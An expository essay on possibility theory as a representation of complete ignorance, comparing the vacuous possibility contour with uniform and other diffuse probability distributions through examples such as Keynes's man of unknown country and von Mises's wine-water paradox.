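# Possibility theory as a representation of complete ignorance, and how it differs from a diffuse probability distribution

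## Possibility contours, upper probabilities and the state of complete ignorance

Possibility theory is a mathematical theory of uncertainty that, like probability theory, assigns numbers between 0 and 1 to the alternatives that might be true of an unknown quantity. The probability of a group of alternatives is the sum of their probabilities, while the possibility of a group is the largest possibility found in it. All possibilities are therefore determined by one function, the possibility contour, which gives each alternative a degree of possibility and has a highest value of 1. In statistics, a degree of possibility usually serves as an upper probability, which is an upper limit on the probability that the alternative may receive. A contour equal to 1 everywhere places no restriction on these probabilities, so possibility theorists use it to represent complete ignorance. Statisticians have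 more often represented this state with a diffuse distribution, a single probability distribution spread evenly or widely over the alternatives.

Several people developed the idea independently. The economist G. L. S. Shackle described expectations by degrees of potential surprise, with 0 for an outcome that would surprise nobody. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki, 2008) notes that one minus the potential surprise is a degree of possibility. The philosopher David Lewis reached a comparative notion of possibility through his work on counterfactual conditionals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Lotfi Zadeh, who had earlier invented fuzzy sets (sets to which things belong by degrees), named the theory in *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility* (1978). He wanted to represent what a vague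 sentence such as "John is young" conveys about John's age. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed the theory from the 1980s onward. Their later survey, *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions* (2015), credits Giles with an early version of the upper-probability interpretation, which fits the general theory of upper and lower probabilities that Peter Walley published in 1991.

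### Known chances and missing information

A state space is a set of mutually exclusive values or situations, exactly one of which is true. For the roll of a die it has six members; for a physical constant it may be the real line. An event is a subset of the state space, and it occurs when the true state lies in it. A probability distribution assigns each event a number from 0 to 1, assigns 1 to the whole space, and is additive, which means that if two events have no state in common, the probability that one or the other occurs is the sum of their probabilities. On a finite state space, a distribution amounts to a list of non-negative numbers, one for each state, that add to 1.

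Assigning probability 1/6 to each face suits a die known to be fair, since the roll is unpredictable but its chances are known. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, compares this with a die of unknown make, which might have a 3 on half its faces or a hidden weight that favours the 6. The unpredictability of a roll with known chances is called aleatory uncertainty, and the lack of information about the die is called epistemic uncertainty. Martin finds it unacceptable that someone who is sure the die is fair and someone who knows nothing about it should assign the same six probabilities. He instead considers every die that might be in play and reports, for each event, the smallest and largest chance that any of them gives it. If every conceivable die is included, those two numbers are 0 and 1 for every event that is neither impossible nor certain.

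*Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (Dubois and Prade, 2013) contains a similar comparison. One person knows nothing about a coin's mechanical properties. Another has tossed a coin a million times and counted as many heads as tails. Both are equally unsure of the next toss, and the same distribution gives heads a probability of 1/2 in both cases. But the first person can learn a good deal by tossing the coin, while the second has almost nothing left to learn. Dubois and Prade accept that choosing the most even distribution may be useful for making decisions, but they object that it does not describe what a person knows.

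### From a contour to a set of distributions

A possibility contour π assigns to each state s a number π(s) between 0 and 1, with supremum 1. (The supremum is the least upper bound. On a finite state space it is simply the largest value, so at least one state has possibility exactly 1.) The contour fixes two numbers for every event A:

Π(A) = the supremum of π(s) over the states s in A

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

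The possibility measure Π assigns an event the possibility of its most possible state. The impossible event, which contains no states, has possibility 0. The necessity measure N assigns an event the degree to which its complement is impossible.

The possibility measure is maxitive: Π(A or B) is the larger of Π(A) and Π(B). An event and its opposite together make up the whole state space, so at least one of them must have possibility 1, and both may, whereas their probabilities must add up to 1. The size of an event does not itself affect its possibility. Adding a thousand states of possibility 0.1 to an event of possibility 0.3 leaves its possibility at 0.3, whereas many small probabilities can add up to a large one. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (Raner, 2026) describes possibility measures as expressing what is not ruled out. This fits the maximum rule, because a group of alternatives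 stays open as long as one of its members does.

If three states, a, b and c, have contour values 1, 0.6 and 0.2, the possibility of {b, c} is 0.6, the larger of the values for b and c, rather than their sum, 0.8. The necessity of {a, b} is one minus the possibility of {c}, which is 0.8. The possibility and necessity of the other events are calculated in the same way.

| Event | Possibility | Necessity |
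|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1 | 0.4 |
| {b} | 0.6 | 0 |
| {c} | 0.2 | 0 |
| {a, b} | 1 | 0.8 |
| {a, c} | 1 | 0.4 |
| {b, c} | 0.6 | 0 |

The link with probability runs through the credal set, the set of all probability distributions P for which P(A) ≤ Π(A) holds for every event A. Applied to the opposite of A, the same condition gives P(A) ≥ N(A), so every member of the credal set stays between necessity and possibility. In the example most of the conditions have no effect. Every event that contains a has possibility 1, which limits nothing. What remains is

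P({c}) ≤ 0.2 and P({b, c}) ≤ 0.6.

The upper bound of 0.6 on the probability of {b} follows from the bound on {b, c}, since {b} is a subset of {b, c}. The credal set is therefore exactly the set of distributions that satisfy the two inequalities.

One such distribution gives a, b and c the probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. It puts 0.2 on {c} and 0.6 on {b, c}, so it reaches both upper bounds at once. Martin and Patel (2026) give a general method for constructing such a distribution in *Probabilistic approximations of possibility measures and fiducial inference for discrete models*. They rank the states by possibility and give each state the difference between its possibility and the next smaller one. State c receives 0.2, b receives 0.6 − 0.2, and a receives 1 − 0.6. They describe the result as the "most diffuse" member of the credal set.

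The set also contains the distribution that puts all its probability on a, and (0.4, 0.6, 0), which reaches the ceiling on {b}. Every member is a weighted average of four corner distributions: (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0, 0.2), (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The uniform distribution is not a member, because it gives c a probability of 1/3, which exceeds the ceiling on {c}. The distribution (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) respects the ceiling on each single state, but it is not a member either, because it puts 0.8 on {b, c}, which exceeds the ceiling on that pair.

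Checking every event becomes laborious when the state space is large, since n states form 2ⁿ events. There is a shorter test. A distribution P is in the credal set exactly when

P(π ≤ α) ≤ α for every α between 0 and 1,

where "π ≤ α" stands for the event that the true state has possibility α or less. Destercke and colleagues use this form for finite spaces and credit Couso and others with a more general proof. The argument is brief. Suppose that P is in the credal set. Every state in the event "π ≤ α" has possibility at most α, so the event has possibility at most α, and its probability cannot be higher. Now suppose instead that the inequality holds for every α, and take any event A. Let α be the possibility of A. Then every state in A has possibility at most α, so A is part of the event "π ≤ α", and P(A) ≤ α = Π(A). In the example the test gives back the two inequalities already found,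 one for α = 0.2 and one for α = 0.6. Statisticians will recognise the condition, because a p-value, the number that a significance test reports, behaves in the same way: if the tested hypothesis is true, the p-value falls at or below α with probability at most α.

Two further facts justify calling Π an upper probability. First, *Distributionally robust possibilistic optimization problems* (2021) notes that the credal set is never empty, since it contains the distribution that puts probability 1 on a state of possibility 1. Second, on a finite space, for every event A, some distribution in the credal set gives A exactly the probability Π(A). If A has possibility α below 1, let s be its most possible state and let t be a state with possibility 1, which must lie outside A. The distribution that gives s probability α and t the rest is in the credal set, because any event containing t has possibility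 1 and any event containing s but not t has possibility at least α. This distribution gives A probability α. If A has possibility 1, a point mass on one of its fully possible states gives A probability 1. So Π(A) is the largest probability of A in the credal set, and N(A) is the smallest.

The credal set may be easier to picture using weights on nested sets of states. Destercke and colleagues show that a contour on a finite space is equivalent to a set of such weights. In the example, the weights are 0.4 on {a}, 0.4 on {a, b} and 0.2 on {a, b, c}. Dubois and Prade interpret each weight as the probability that a person knows only that the true state lies in the given set. The information doesn't determine how to divide the 0.4 on {a, b} between a and b. The credal set contains exactly the probability distributions that result from dividing each weight among the states in its set.

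If an event has a small possibility, its probability is small under every distribution in the credal set, but a large possibility supports no conclusion. Martin and Patel say much the same, that only small values carry inferential weight. In the example, {c} has probability at most 0.2 under every distribution in the set, whereas {a, c} has possibility 1 and a probability that can be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. Positive support for an event is measured by its necessity, which is one minus the possibility of its complement. The necessity of {a, b} is 0.8 because {c} has possibility 0.2.

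Possibility and probability can differ widely, as in Zadeh's example of the number of eggs Hans eats for breakfast. The degree of possibility is 1 for each number from one to four, then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for five to eight. The probabilities are 0.1 for one egg, 0.8 for two, 0.1 for three and 0 for any larger number. Three eggs are therefore fully possible but rather improbable. Zadeh used the degree of possibility to mean how easily Hans could eat that many eggs, and he treated its connection with probability as a loose rule of thumb. His figures nevertheless satisfy the stricter condition above, since all the probability lies on numbers of eggs with possibility 1.

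The theory's simplicity comes with a restriction on the intervals it can express. Because an event or its opposite always has possibility 1, the interval from N(A) to Π(A) must start at 0, end at 1, or both. Destercke and colleagues stress that this will sometimes be too crude. For example, no single contour on the two states of a coin can express the judgement that the probability of heads lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Two contours together can express it. One gives heads possibility 1 and tails 3/4, the other gives heads 3/4 and tails 1, and the distributions common to both credal sets are exactly those that put the probability of heads between the two limits. A single contour can express complete ignorance, since its interval starts at 0 and ends at 1.

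### The contour equal to 1 everywhere

The vacuous contour sets π(s) = 1 for every state s. Let A be any event other than the impossible event and the certain event. Both A and its complement contain at least one state, so both have possibility 1. Therefore Π(A) = 1 and N(A) = 1 − 1 = 0, so A has upper probability 1 and lower probability 0.

A probability distribution belongs to the credal set if it gives no event a probability greater than that event's possibility. The impossible event has probability 0 and possibility 0, and every other event has possibility 1, which no probability exceeds. The credal set therefore contains every distribution on the state space, including the uniform distribution and the point masses, which put probability 1 on a single state. The point masses also show that the probability of A can reach both ends of the interval from 0 to 1, since it is 1 for a point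 mass on a state inside A and 0 for one on a state outside A.

No other contour has this property. If π(s) is below 1 for some state s, the point mass on s gives {s} probability 1, which exceeds its possibility π(s), so the point mass is not in the credal set.

The set contains point masses, which may seem odd because people tend to picture ignorance as a flat distribution. But complete ignorance about a quantity gives no grounds for excluding any distribution, including concentrated ones, as Martin, Singer and Williams (2025) stress in *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression*. For example, a person who knows nothing about a die cannot rule out that it always lands on 6.

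Complete knowledge is the opposite extreme. Its contour equals 1 at one state and 0 at all the others, and its credal set contains only the point mass on that state. Dubois and Prade order the contours between the two extremes by specificity, where one contour is at least as specific as another if it is nowhere higher. Their principle of minimal specificity says that nobody may rule out a hypothesis unless they know it to be impossible. A person without information therefore has no reason to lower any value below 1 and keeps the vacuous contour. Accepting that {a, b} is certain to degree 0.8 and {a} to degree 0.4 lowers it to the contour 1, 0.6, 0.2 in the example.

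Complete ignorance in this strict sense is a limiting case. Martin observes that statisticians assume it more often than any other state of prior information, but that in applications researchers arguably rarely know literally nothing about the quantity of interest.

### Why one distribution cannot replace the set

Suppose that the state space has at least two states and that a single distribution P is meant to represent complete ignorance. Take an event A that is neither impossible nor certain. The vacuous contour gives both A and its complement an upper probability of 1 and a lower probability of 0. Additivity requires P(A) + P(not A) = 1, so P cannot match the upper probabilities, which sum to 2, or the lower probabilities, which sum to 0. This holds for every P, so making the distribution flatter or wider does not help.

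The usual probabilistic representation of complete ignorance is the uniform distribution. On the states a, b and c, it gives {a} a probability of exactly 1/3 and {a, b} exactly 2/3. Taken as a complete description of what is known, it excludes every other distribution, including (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), although a person in complete ignorance has no grounds for excluding any of them. Martin (2023), in *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, II. General framework*, makes a related point about inference from data. In his view, a probability distribution must contain an enormous amount of information because it gives a completely precise answer to every question, and it is unrealistic to expect so much from data and a model alone.

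Dubois and Prade use a horse race to show that no fixed probability, such as 1/2, can represent ignorance about every proposition. Suppose a person knows nothing about whether horse number 4 will win, or whether a horse with an even number will win, and so gives both propositions the same probability. Because horse 4 has an even number, the probability that some other even-numbered horse wins is the difference between the two, which is 0 whatever the fixed value is. The person started from ignorance and has become certain that horses 2 and 6 will lose. With the vacuous contour, all three propositions have lower probability 0 and upper probability 1, and no such conclusion follows. Defenders of probability reply that one should first list the horses and then spread the probability evenly over them, but the answer then depends on how one draws up the list.

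A more principled objection comes from a theorem of the physicist Richard Cox, which the artificial intelligence researcher Peter Cheeseman used to defend probability against its new rivals. Cox set down requirements for a numerical measure of reasonable credibility and tried to prove that only probability measures meet them. One requirement is that the credibility of "not b" should be a function of the credibility of b. Possibility measures do not meet it. Under the vacuous contour, b and "not b" both have possibility 1. For a person who knows b to be true, b still has possibility 1, but "not b" has possibility 0. Dubois and Prade answer that the requirement assumes what is in dispute, namely that one number is enough for a proposition and its opposite. Their answer seems to remove the theorem as a reason to reject upper probabilities, but it does not by itself show that anyone needs them.

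A defender of single distributions can distinguish the untested coin from the one tossed a million times by putting a distribution over each coin's chance of heads, but this does not represent complete ignorance. The distribution is uniform between 0 and 1 for the untested coin and concentrated tightly around 1/2 for the tested one. Both give a probability of 1/2 to heads on the next toss, but a short run of heads would shift the opinion about the untested coin and barely change the opinion about the other. This is a good reply to the complaint that single distributions cannot tell the cases apart. However, a distribution over chances is itself additive, so the proof above applies to it unchanged. For the untested coin, it gives a probability of exactly 0.1 to the claim that the chance of heads lies between 0.5 and 0.6.

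The proof assumes that a representation of ignorance must leave every distribution open, which a critic may reject. Someone who regards a distribution as a report of their own degrees of belief, rather than as a candidate description of the world, can be ignorant about a die and still hold precise degrees of belief about the next roll. They can accept the mathematics but deny that the set of all distributions is what needs to be represented. Whether precise degrees of belief are reasonable depends on how they perform when the person has to bet, choose or learn.

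Possibility contours have a corresponding weakness in that they cannot represent the fair die. A measure that is both additive and maxitive cannot give positive probability to two different states, since the sum of two positive numbers is larger than either. On a finite space, the only probability distributions that are also possibility measures are therefore the point masses. A standard conversion, the probability-to-possibility transform, gives each state a possibility equal to the total probability of all states no more probable than it. Martin and Patel explain that, among contours that rank the states in the same order as the original distribution, this one has the smallest credal set containing that distribution. Applied to the fair die, the transform gives every face a possibility of 1, because all faces are equally probable. The result is the vacuous contour, which also represents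 knowing nothing about the die. A contour with the values 1, 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 is more specific and still has the uniform distribution in its credal set, but nothing about a fair die justifies ranking the faces in that order. Distinguishing the fair die from the unknown die requires general credal sets, which represent the fair die by a set with one member and the unknown die by the set of all distributions.

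## A man of unknown country: ignorance over a list of alternatives

Anyone who spreads probability evenly over a list of alternatives must first decide what belongs on the list. The economist John Maynard Keynes showed why this choice matters in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Suppose a person knows nothing about the area or population of any country and wonders where a certain man lives. The person has no reason to prefer Great Britain to France, so the man seems equally likely to live in either. By the same reasoning, he is as likely to live in Ireland as in France, and as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. These judgements contradict each other, since the first two make the British Isles twice as likely as France.

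Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, supposes that the man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. Equal probabilities give France a probability of 1/3. Merging Ireland and Great Britain into a single entry, the British Isles, raises France's probability to 1/2, although nobody has learned anything about the man. Dividing Great Britain into England, Scotland and Wales instead lowers it to 1/5, and dividing France into nine regions while leaving the British Isles whole raises it to 9/10.

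Keynes named the rule behind these judgements the principle of indifference. Under this rule, we should give equal belief, which usually means equal probability, to alternatives when we have no reason to prefer one to another. The vacuous contour also treats the alternatives alike, but merging some of them does not change the values it assigns. France and the British Isles are neither certain nor impossible on either list, so both keep possibility 1 and necessity 0.

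| | France, Ireland, Great Britain | France, British Isles |
|---|---|---|
| France, with equal probabilities | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| British Isles, with equal probabilities | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| France, with the vacuous contour | possibility 1, necessity 0 | possibility 1, necessity 0 |
| British Isles, with the vacuous contour | possibility 1, necessity 0 | possibility 1, necessity 0 |

The list still has to be complete. Leaving out Belgium assigns it possibility 0, and a person who knows nothing about the man has no grounds for ruling it out.

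### One value for every open proposition

Philosophers have usually blamed the principle of indifference for such contradictions. Norton defends it and blames the assumption that degrees of belief must be probabilities. He considers it nearly a platitude that someone with no grounds for choosing between two outcomes should believe them equally. He therefore works out what the principle implies for degrees of belief that need not be numbers. He mainly requires that they be comparable, and that no proposition receive less belief than one that implies it.

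Norton's first argument uses merging. Indifference gives the three countries the same degree of belief, somewhere between complete disbelief and certainty. When Ireland is merged into the British Isles, indifference also gives France and the British Isles the same degree. France is on both lists and must have the same degree on each, so the British Isles receive as much belief as Ireland alone. Merging other pairs gives the same result. Every contingent proposition (one that is neither certain nor impossible) therefore has the same value, which Norton writes as *I*, for ignorance.

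A critic could object that the two lists differ in length and that indifference may hold over only one of them. Norton concedes that this makes the merging argument less secure, and his second argument avoids the problem by exchanging each proposition with its negation. He imagines a secret code whose numbers stand for all sixteen logical combinations of "land" and "sea". There are two code books, and each number's meaning in one is the negation of its meaning in the other. Someone waiting for a message has decided how far to believe the content of each number, and then discovers that the sender is using the other book. Number 6, which meant "sea", now means "not sea". Someone wholly ignorant about land and sea has no reason to revise the degree of belief attached to number 6, so "sea" and "not sea" must be equally credible.

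The same exchange applies to the man of unknown country. France must have the same value as "not France", and Ireland the same value as "not Ireland". A man from Ireland is not from France, so Ireland cannot receive more belief than "not France", which has the same value as France. By the same reasoning, France cannot receive more belief than Ireland. All three countries and all three pairs of countries therefore share one value. If that value were a probability, it would have to be 1/2, and the probabilities of the three countries would add up to 3/2. Keynes derived the same impossible total for a book of unknown colour, where red, black and blue would each have probability 1/2.

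The vacuous contour also gives all six of these propositions the same value, if the value is the pair of necessity and possibility. The pair is (0, 1) for each proposition and for its negation. No other pair of lower and upper probabilities would work. If a proposition and its negation have the same pair, it must have the form (x, 1 − x). If all six propositions have this pair, every distribution in the credal set gives each country at least x, and therefore gives any one country at most 1 − 2x. The upper probability of a country can then be 1 − x only if x is 0.

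Norton does not accept this translation of his single value. One of his complaints is that in belief functions, a family of lower probabilities that includes necessity measures, a belief of 0 in a proposition can express either ignorance or disbelief, and one must check the negation to tell which. This is a fair complaint about necessity alone, but the pair of necessity and possibility removes the ambiguity, since ignorance is (0, 1) and disbelief is (0, 0).

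Norton's complaint about credal sets is harder to answer. He expects ignorance to stay the same when all propositions are swapped with their negations at once, a condition he calls self-duality. A set of probability distributions does not meet this condition. Suppose a distribution gives France, Ireland and Great Britain the probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The swap turns these into 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, which add up to 2, so the result is not a probability distribution and cannot belong to a credal set. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, concludes that anyone who uses credal sets must reformulate or abandon self-duality.

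His own version takes one proposition at a time. For each distribution in the set and each contingent proposition, some distribution in the set must give the proposition the probability that the first one gives its negation. The set of all distributions meets this condition. For the proposition that the man is French, for example, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) can be paired with (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Benétreau-Dupin finds no compelling reason to demand more, and the code-book story seems to support only this weaker condition, since it concerns how credible each message is. But the condition is very weak, and he admits that a set giving a proposition only the probabilities 0.49 and 0.51 would satisfy it. In the three-country case, the further requirement that all six propositions have the same interval excludes such narrow sets.

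Benétreau-Dupin does not recommend the set of all distributions for practical inquiry either, because no amount of data narrows it. He prefers smaller sets that express "near-ignorance". One of his examples contains (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and the two distributions that put the 0.9 on the second or third alternative. With this set, the range of probabilities again depends on how the alternatives are listed. The probability of France ranges from 0.05 to 0.9, and that of the British Isles from 0.1 to 0.95.

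### Defences of equal probabilities

Keynes did not give up the principle of indifference. He restricted it to alternatives that we cannot divide into further alternatives of the same kind. The British Isles divide into Ireland and Great Britain, so they may not stand on a list beside France. If "country" has a definition under which no country contains another, the principle applies to countries and France returns to 1/3. "Red" and "not red" fail the test, because "not red" divides into black, blue and the rest. (A continuous quantity causes more trouble, since any range of values divides into smaller ranges.)

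In this solution the answer depends on the definition of a country, and is 1/5 if England, Scotland and Wales each count as one. When Keynes introduced the example, he also remarked that the number of subdivisions we can name in a place is not plausibly evidence of how many people live there. It is hard to see why defining which names to include should make the count evidence. Norton thinks it far-fetched that some property of one list could justify indifference over that list only. He adds that even if such a property existed, the contradiction would return for anyone who did not know of it. A privileged list is most convincing when knowledge supports it, as with the six faces of a symmetrical die, but a person with that knowledge is not completely ignorant.

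Another defence is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the available information. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, it is the sum of the terms −pᵢ log pᵢ, and without further information the uniform distribution has the most. The physicist E. T. Jaynes promoted this as a general rule for choosing probabilities, but the rule does not help with the choice of list. Over the three countries, equal probabilities have an entropy of 1.10 (using natural logarithms) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) has 1.04, so the rule gives France 1/3. Over France and the British Isles, (1/2, 1/2) has 0.69 and (1/3, 2/3) has 0.64, so the rule gives France 1/2.

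The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has tried to derive equal probabilities from the aim of having accurate beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* sets out his argument. The ideal degree of belief is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, takes the squared distance of each degree of belief from its ideal and adds these up. Pettigrew combines scores of this type with Minimax, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that someone believes to degree p that the man is French and to degree 1 − p that he is from the British Isles. The penalties are

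2(1 − p)² if he is French, and 2p² if he is from the British Isles.

The worst-case penalty is smallest at p = 1/2, where the penalty is 1/2 in both cases. Any other value of p makes one of the two penalties larger than 1/2. For example, p = 1/3 gives a penalty of 8/9 if the man turns out to be French.

If the same person now considers three countries, believing in each to degree 1/3 brings a penalty of (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3, wherever the man comes from. Keeping 1/2 for France and giving 1/4 to each of the others brings a penalty of 0.875 if the man is Irish. So 1/2 is the safest degree of belief in France on the shorter list but not on the longer one. Pettigrew's theorem takes the set of possible states as given and does not determine which set to use. A defender may reply that people with different questions in mind need not agree. That is consistent, but the probability then depends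 on the choice of question as well as on ignorance about the man.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates an objection to minimax with two bets on whether the number of stars is odd or even. The first pays £1 if it is even and £1,000,000 if it is odd, and the second pays £2 either way. Minimax selects the second bet, which few people would choose. According to *Testing Minimax for Rational Ignorant Agents* (2017), Pettigrew gives no argument for the rule and suggests that the caution behind it is "normative bedrock".

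In *Learning is a Risky Business*, Myrvold (2017) objects that the recommended probabilities make it impossible to learn from experience. An example that Keynes takes from Johannes von Kries shows how this can happen. Two cards from different packs lie face down, and someone turns one over and sees that it is black. If the four possible arrangements of black and red were equally probable at the start, the probability that the other card is black is still 1/2, so seeing the first card gives no information about the second. If instead the three possible totals (both black, both red, one of each) were equally probable, the probability is 2/3. The choice of list therefore determines whether a person can learn anything from the first card. Pettigrew has since changed his position. His *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022) allows rules that give weight to better outcomes as well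 as the worst, and it no longer requires equal probabilities.

Accuracy also causes difficulties for credal sets. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield proved one of several such results for a proposition and its negation. She assumes that accuracy is a real number, and that for single distributions it varies continuously and is greatest when the distribution gives the truth probability 1. She also assumes that no credal set is at least as accurate as a single distribution in both states and more accurate in one. Then for every credal set, some single distribution is exactly as accurate in each state. If the measure also agrees with the Brier score for single distributions and treats the two states alike, the set of all distributions must be exactly as accurate as the distribution that gives each state probability 1/2.

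Nobody then has to use a credal set for the sake of accuracy, which is a problem for those who think that missing evidence sometimes requires one. But a tie does not show that the set is a mistake. Its defenders can say that the two representations differ in how well they fit the evidence, which a comparison of beliefs with the truth does not measure. Jason Konek, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also reports, rejects the demand for one measure of accuracy that suits every situation. He holds that a measure of accuracy also expresses an attitude to the risk of error, and that it is enough for each coherent credal set to come out best on some legitimate measure.

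### Ten treasure chests

Giving every contingent proposition the same value means that a proposition covering several alternatives gets no more confidence than one covering a single alternative, which many people find hard to accept. Filomeno, in *Suspension of judgment, non-additivity, and additivity of possibilities*, imagines Indiana Jones in front of ten chests, knowing only that one of them contains treasure. The vacuous contour gives chest 1 and the group of chests 5, 6 and 7 the same pair, (0, 1). Filomeno agrees that Jones has no grounds for assigning each chest a probability of 1/10, but argues that he should still be more confident in any larger group than in any smaller one.

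One of his arguments covers cases where one group contains the other. Adding chest 3 to chests 1 and 2 can only create another opportunity to be right. His other argument covers groups that do not overlap. Suppose one path leads to chests 1 and 2 and another to the remaining eight. Being more confident in the first path is accurate in two of the ten possible cases and inaccurate in eight, and the numbers are reversed for the second path. Minimax cannot separate the two because their worst cases are equally bad. A refinement called Leximin also compares the second-worst cases, then the third-worst, and so on. It breaks the tie at the third comparison, where confidence in the path with eight chests is accurate and confidence in the other path is still inaccurate.

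The Leximin argument depends on counting ten cases separately. In 1954 John Milnor proposed an axiom under which cases with identical outcomes count only once. Merging them leaves two cases, one for each path, and the preference disappears. Filomeno accepts the axiom for people who do not know what the real possibilities are, but rejects it for Jones, who has a definite list of chests, each with some chance of holding the treasure. The same problem arises with the man's country, because Leximin favours the British Isles over France only if Ireland and Great Britain count separately.

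A defender of the vacuous contour can accept the argument about nested groups. Every distribution in the credal set gives chests 1, 2 and 3 at least as much probability as chests 1 and 2, a relation that the pair (0, 1) leaves out. If each chest has some chance of holding the treasure, as Filomeno assumes, the larger group is strictly more probable under every remaining distribution. Comparing the groups one distribution at a time therefore ranks them as he wants, although each group's lower and upper probabilities are still 0 and 1.

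The same comparison does not rank chests 5, 6 and 7 against chest 1. One of the remaining distributions puts 0.91 on chest 1 and 0.01 on each of the others, so the group of three has a probability of only 0.03. Nothing Jones knows excludes this distribution, so to prefer the three chests he would have to add a judgement that the chests deserve roughly equal treatment. Perhaps he should, since the chests may look alike and he has no reason to single one out, but then he is relying on the principle of indifference again. Filomeno allows that someone who wants to be as cautious as possible may remain agnostic about groups like these.

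The preference for three chests may be appealing partly because of a different situation, in which Jones picks the chests at random. Wherever the treasure is, three chests drawn at random from ten include it with probability 3/10, and a single chest drawn the same way contains it with probability 1/10. These chances come from the draw, so they don't apply to a group that somebody else has already fixed, such as chests 5, 6 and 7.

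## A glass of wine and water: ignorance about a continuous quantity

Keynes restricted equal probabilities to alternatives that we cannot divide further, but a continuous quantity has no such alternatives. The usual substitute is a uniform density, which gives equal probability to ranges of equal length. The probabilities then depend on how we measure the quantity, as the mathematician Richard von Mises showed with a mixture of wine and water.

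Norton uses a symmetrical version of the problem. A glass contains wine and water, and we know only that the ratio of water to wine, x, lies between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water, 1/x, therefore also lies between 1/2 and 2. A uniform density on x gives a probability of 2/3 that the glass holds at least as much water as wine, because x is then between 1 and 2, an interval of length 1 in a range of length 1.5. A uniform density on 1/x gives the same event a probability of 1/3, because 1/x is then between 1/2 and 1, an interval of length 0.5 in a range of the same length, 1.5.

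In von Mises's version, the ratio ranged from 1 to 2 and its reciprocal from 1/2 to 1, so a critic could look for a reason to prefer one scale. But in Norton's version, swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns the description of either ratio into that of the other, so any apparent reason to prefer one applies equally to the other.

### Changing the scale

A density is a probability per unit of length. Moving from x to 1/x stretches some ranges and compresses others. The range of x from 1.9 to 2, for example, has a length of 0.1, but on the scale of 1/x it runs from 0.5 to about 0.526. The event is the same, so its probability must stay the same, and the density there has to be almost four times as high. In general, if y = 1/x, then

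density of y = density of x × |dx/dy| = density of x × 1/y².

The factor |dx/dy| is the Jacobian, the rate at which x changes as y changes. A uniform density on x is 2/3 everywhere, but on the scale of y it falls from 8/3 at y = 1/2 to 1/6 at y = 2. Someone who claims to know nothing about the ratio of water to wine therefore holds a definite opinion about the ratio of wine to water, with a density sixteen times as high at one end as at the other. In *Positioning belief functions among uncertainty theories*, Dubois calls this instability and remarks that "ignorance produces information".

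A contour gives a degree of possibility to each value, with no reference to length, so it needs no Jacobian. If y = T(x) for some function T, then

possibility of y = supremum of the possibility of x over all x with T(x) = y.

Each value of 1/x comes from only one x, so it has the same degree of possibility as that x. If every x between 1/2 and 2 has possibility 1, so does every value of 1/x between 1/2 and 2. The rule also covers functions that send several values to one. If every number from −1 to 1 has possibility 1, so does every square from 0 to 1. But a uniform density on the same numbers gives a probability of 1/2 that the square is below 1/4.

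No single distribution contradicts itself here. The distribution that is uniform on x, for example, gives the event a probability of 2/3 on every scale. The contradiction comes from the rule "when ignorant, be uniform", which selects a different distribution for each scale. The corresponding rule for contours, the principle of minimal specificity, selects the constant contour on every scale. But it gives the event a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0, which is much less informative than a single probability.

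### A density that treats both ratios alike

The best probabilistic answer starts from the symmetry itself. If nothing distinguishes the two ratios, the same density function p should describe both. Combined with the Jacobian, this requires

p(1/x) × 1/x = p(x) × x.

A constant density fails the condition. The best-known density that satisfies it is p(x) = 1/(x ln 4), which is uniform on the logarithm of the ratio. Since ln(1/x) = −ln x, the logarithms cover a range centred on 0, and the probability of at least as much water as wine is 1/2.

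This is a sensible answer to that question, but the symmetry does not answer others. Norton notes that one can choose almost any density for x between 1 and 2, and the condition then determines the density below 1. A uniform density on the share of water in the glass, which lies between 1/3 and 2/3, is another solution. So is a density that puts all its probability on ratios above 1.9 and their reciprocals. Every solution gives probability 1/2 to x being at least 1, but the probability that x is at least 3/2 ranges from 0 to 1/2 across solutions.

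| Representation | x is at least 1 | x is at least 3/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on x | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Uniform on 1/x | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Uniform on the logarithm of x | 1/2 | 0.21 |
| Uniform on the share of water | 1/2 | 0.20 |
| Constant contour | possibility 1, necessity 0 | possibility 1, necessity 0 |

A stronger symmetry would single out the density proportional to 1/x. According to *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025), it is the only assignment for a distance that stays the same when all distances are multiplied by a constant. Jaynes argued similarly that two completely ignorant experimenters, one measuring an unknown duration in minutes and the other in seconds, should use the same function. Norton objects that they are not in the same position, since both know that the first number will be a sixtieth of the second. In any case, the argument does not fit the glass, because doubling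 x moves its range to between 1 and 4, so we have different information about the doubled ratio. Rescaling leaves the problem unchanged only if the range runs from 0 to infinity, and over that range the density 1/x integrates to infinity.

### Too many symmetries

The less we know about a quantity, the more symmetries a density must have to represent our ignorance, and Norton proves that soon no density can have them all. Suppose we know only that a quantity x lies between 0 and 1. We could equally well describe it by 1 − x, or by 1 − √(2x − x²). Both transformations map the interval onto itself and reverse the order of its values. Applying either one twice returns the original value, so the old and new descriptions are related in the same way in both directions. If our ignorance is the same under both descriptions, the density must be the same too.

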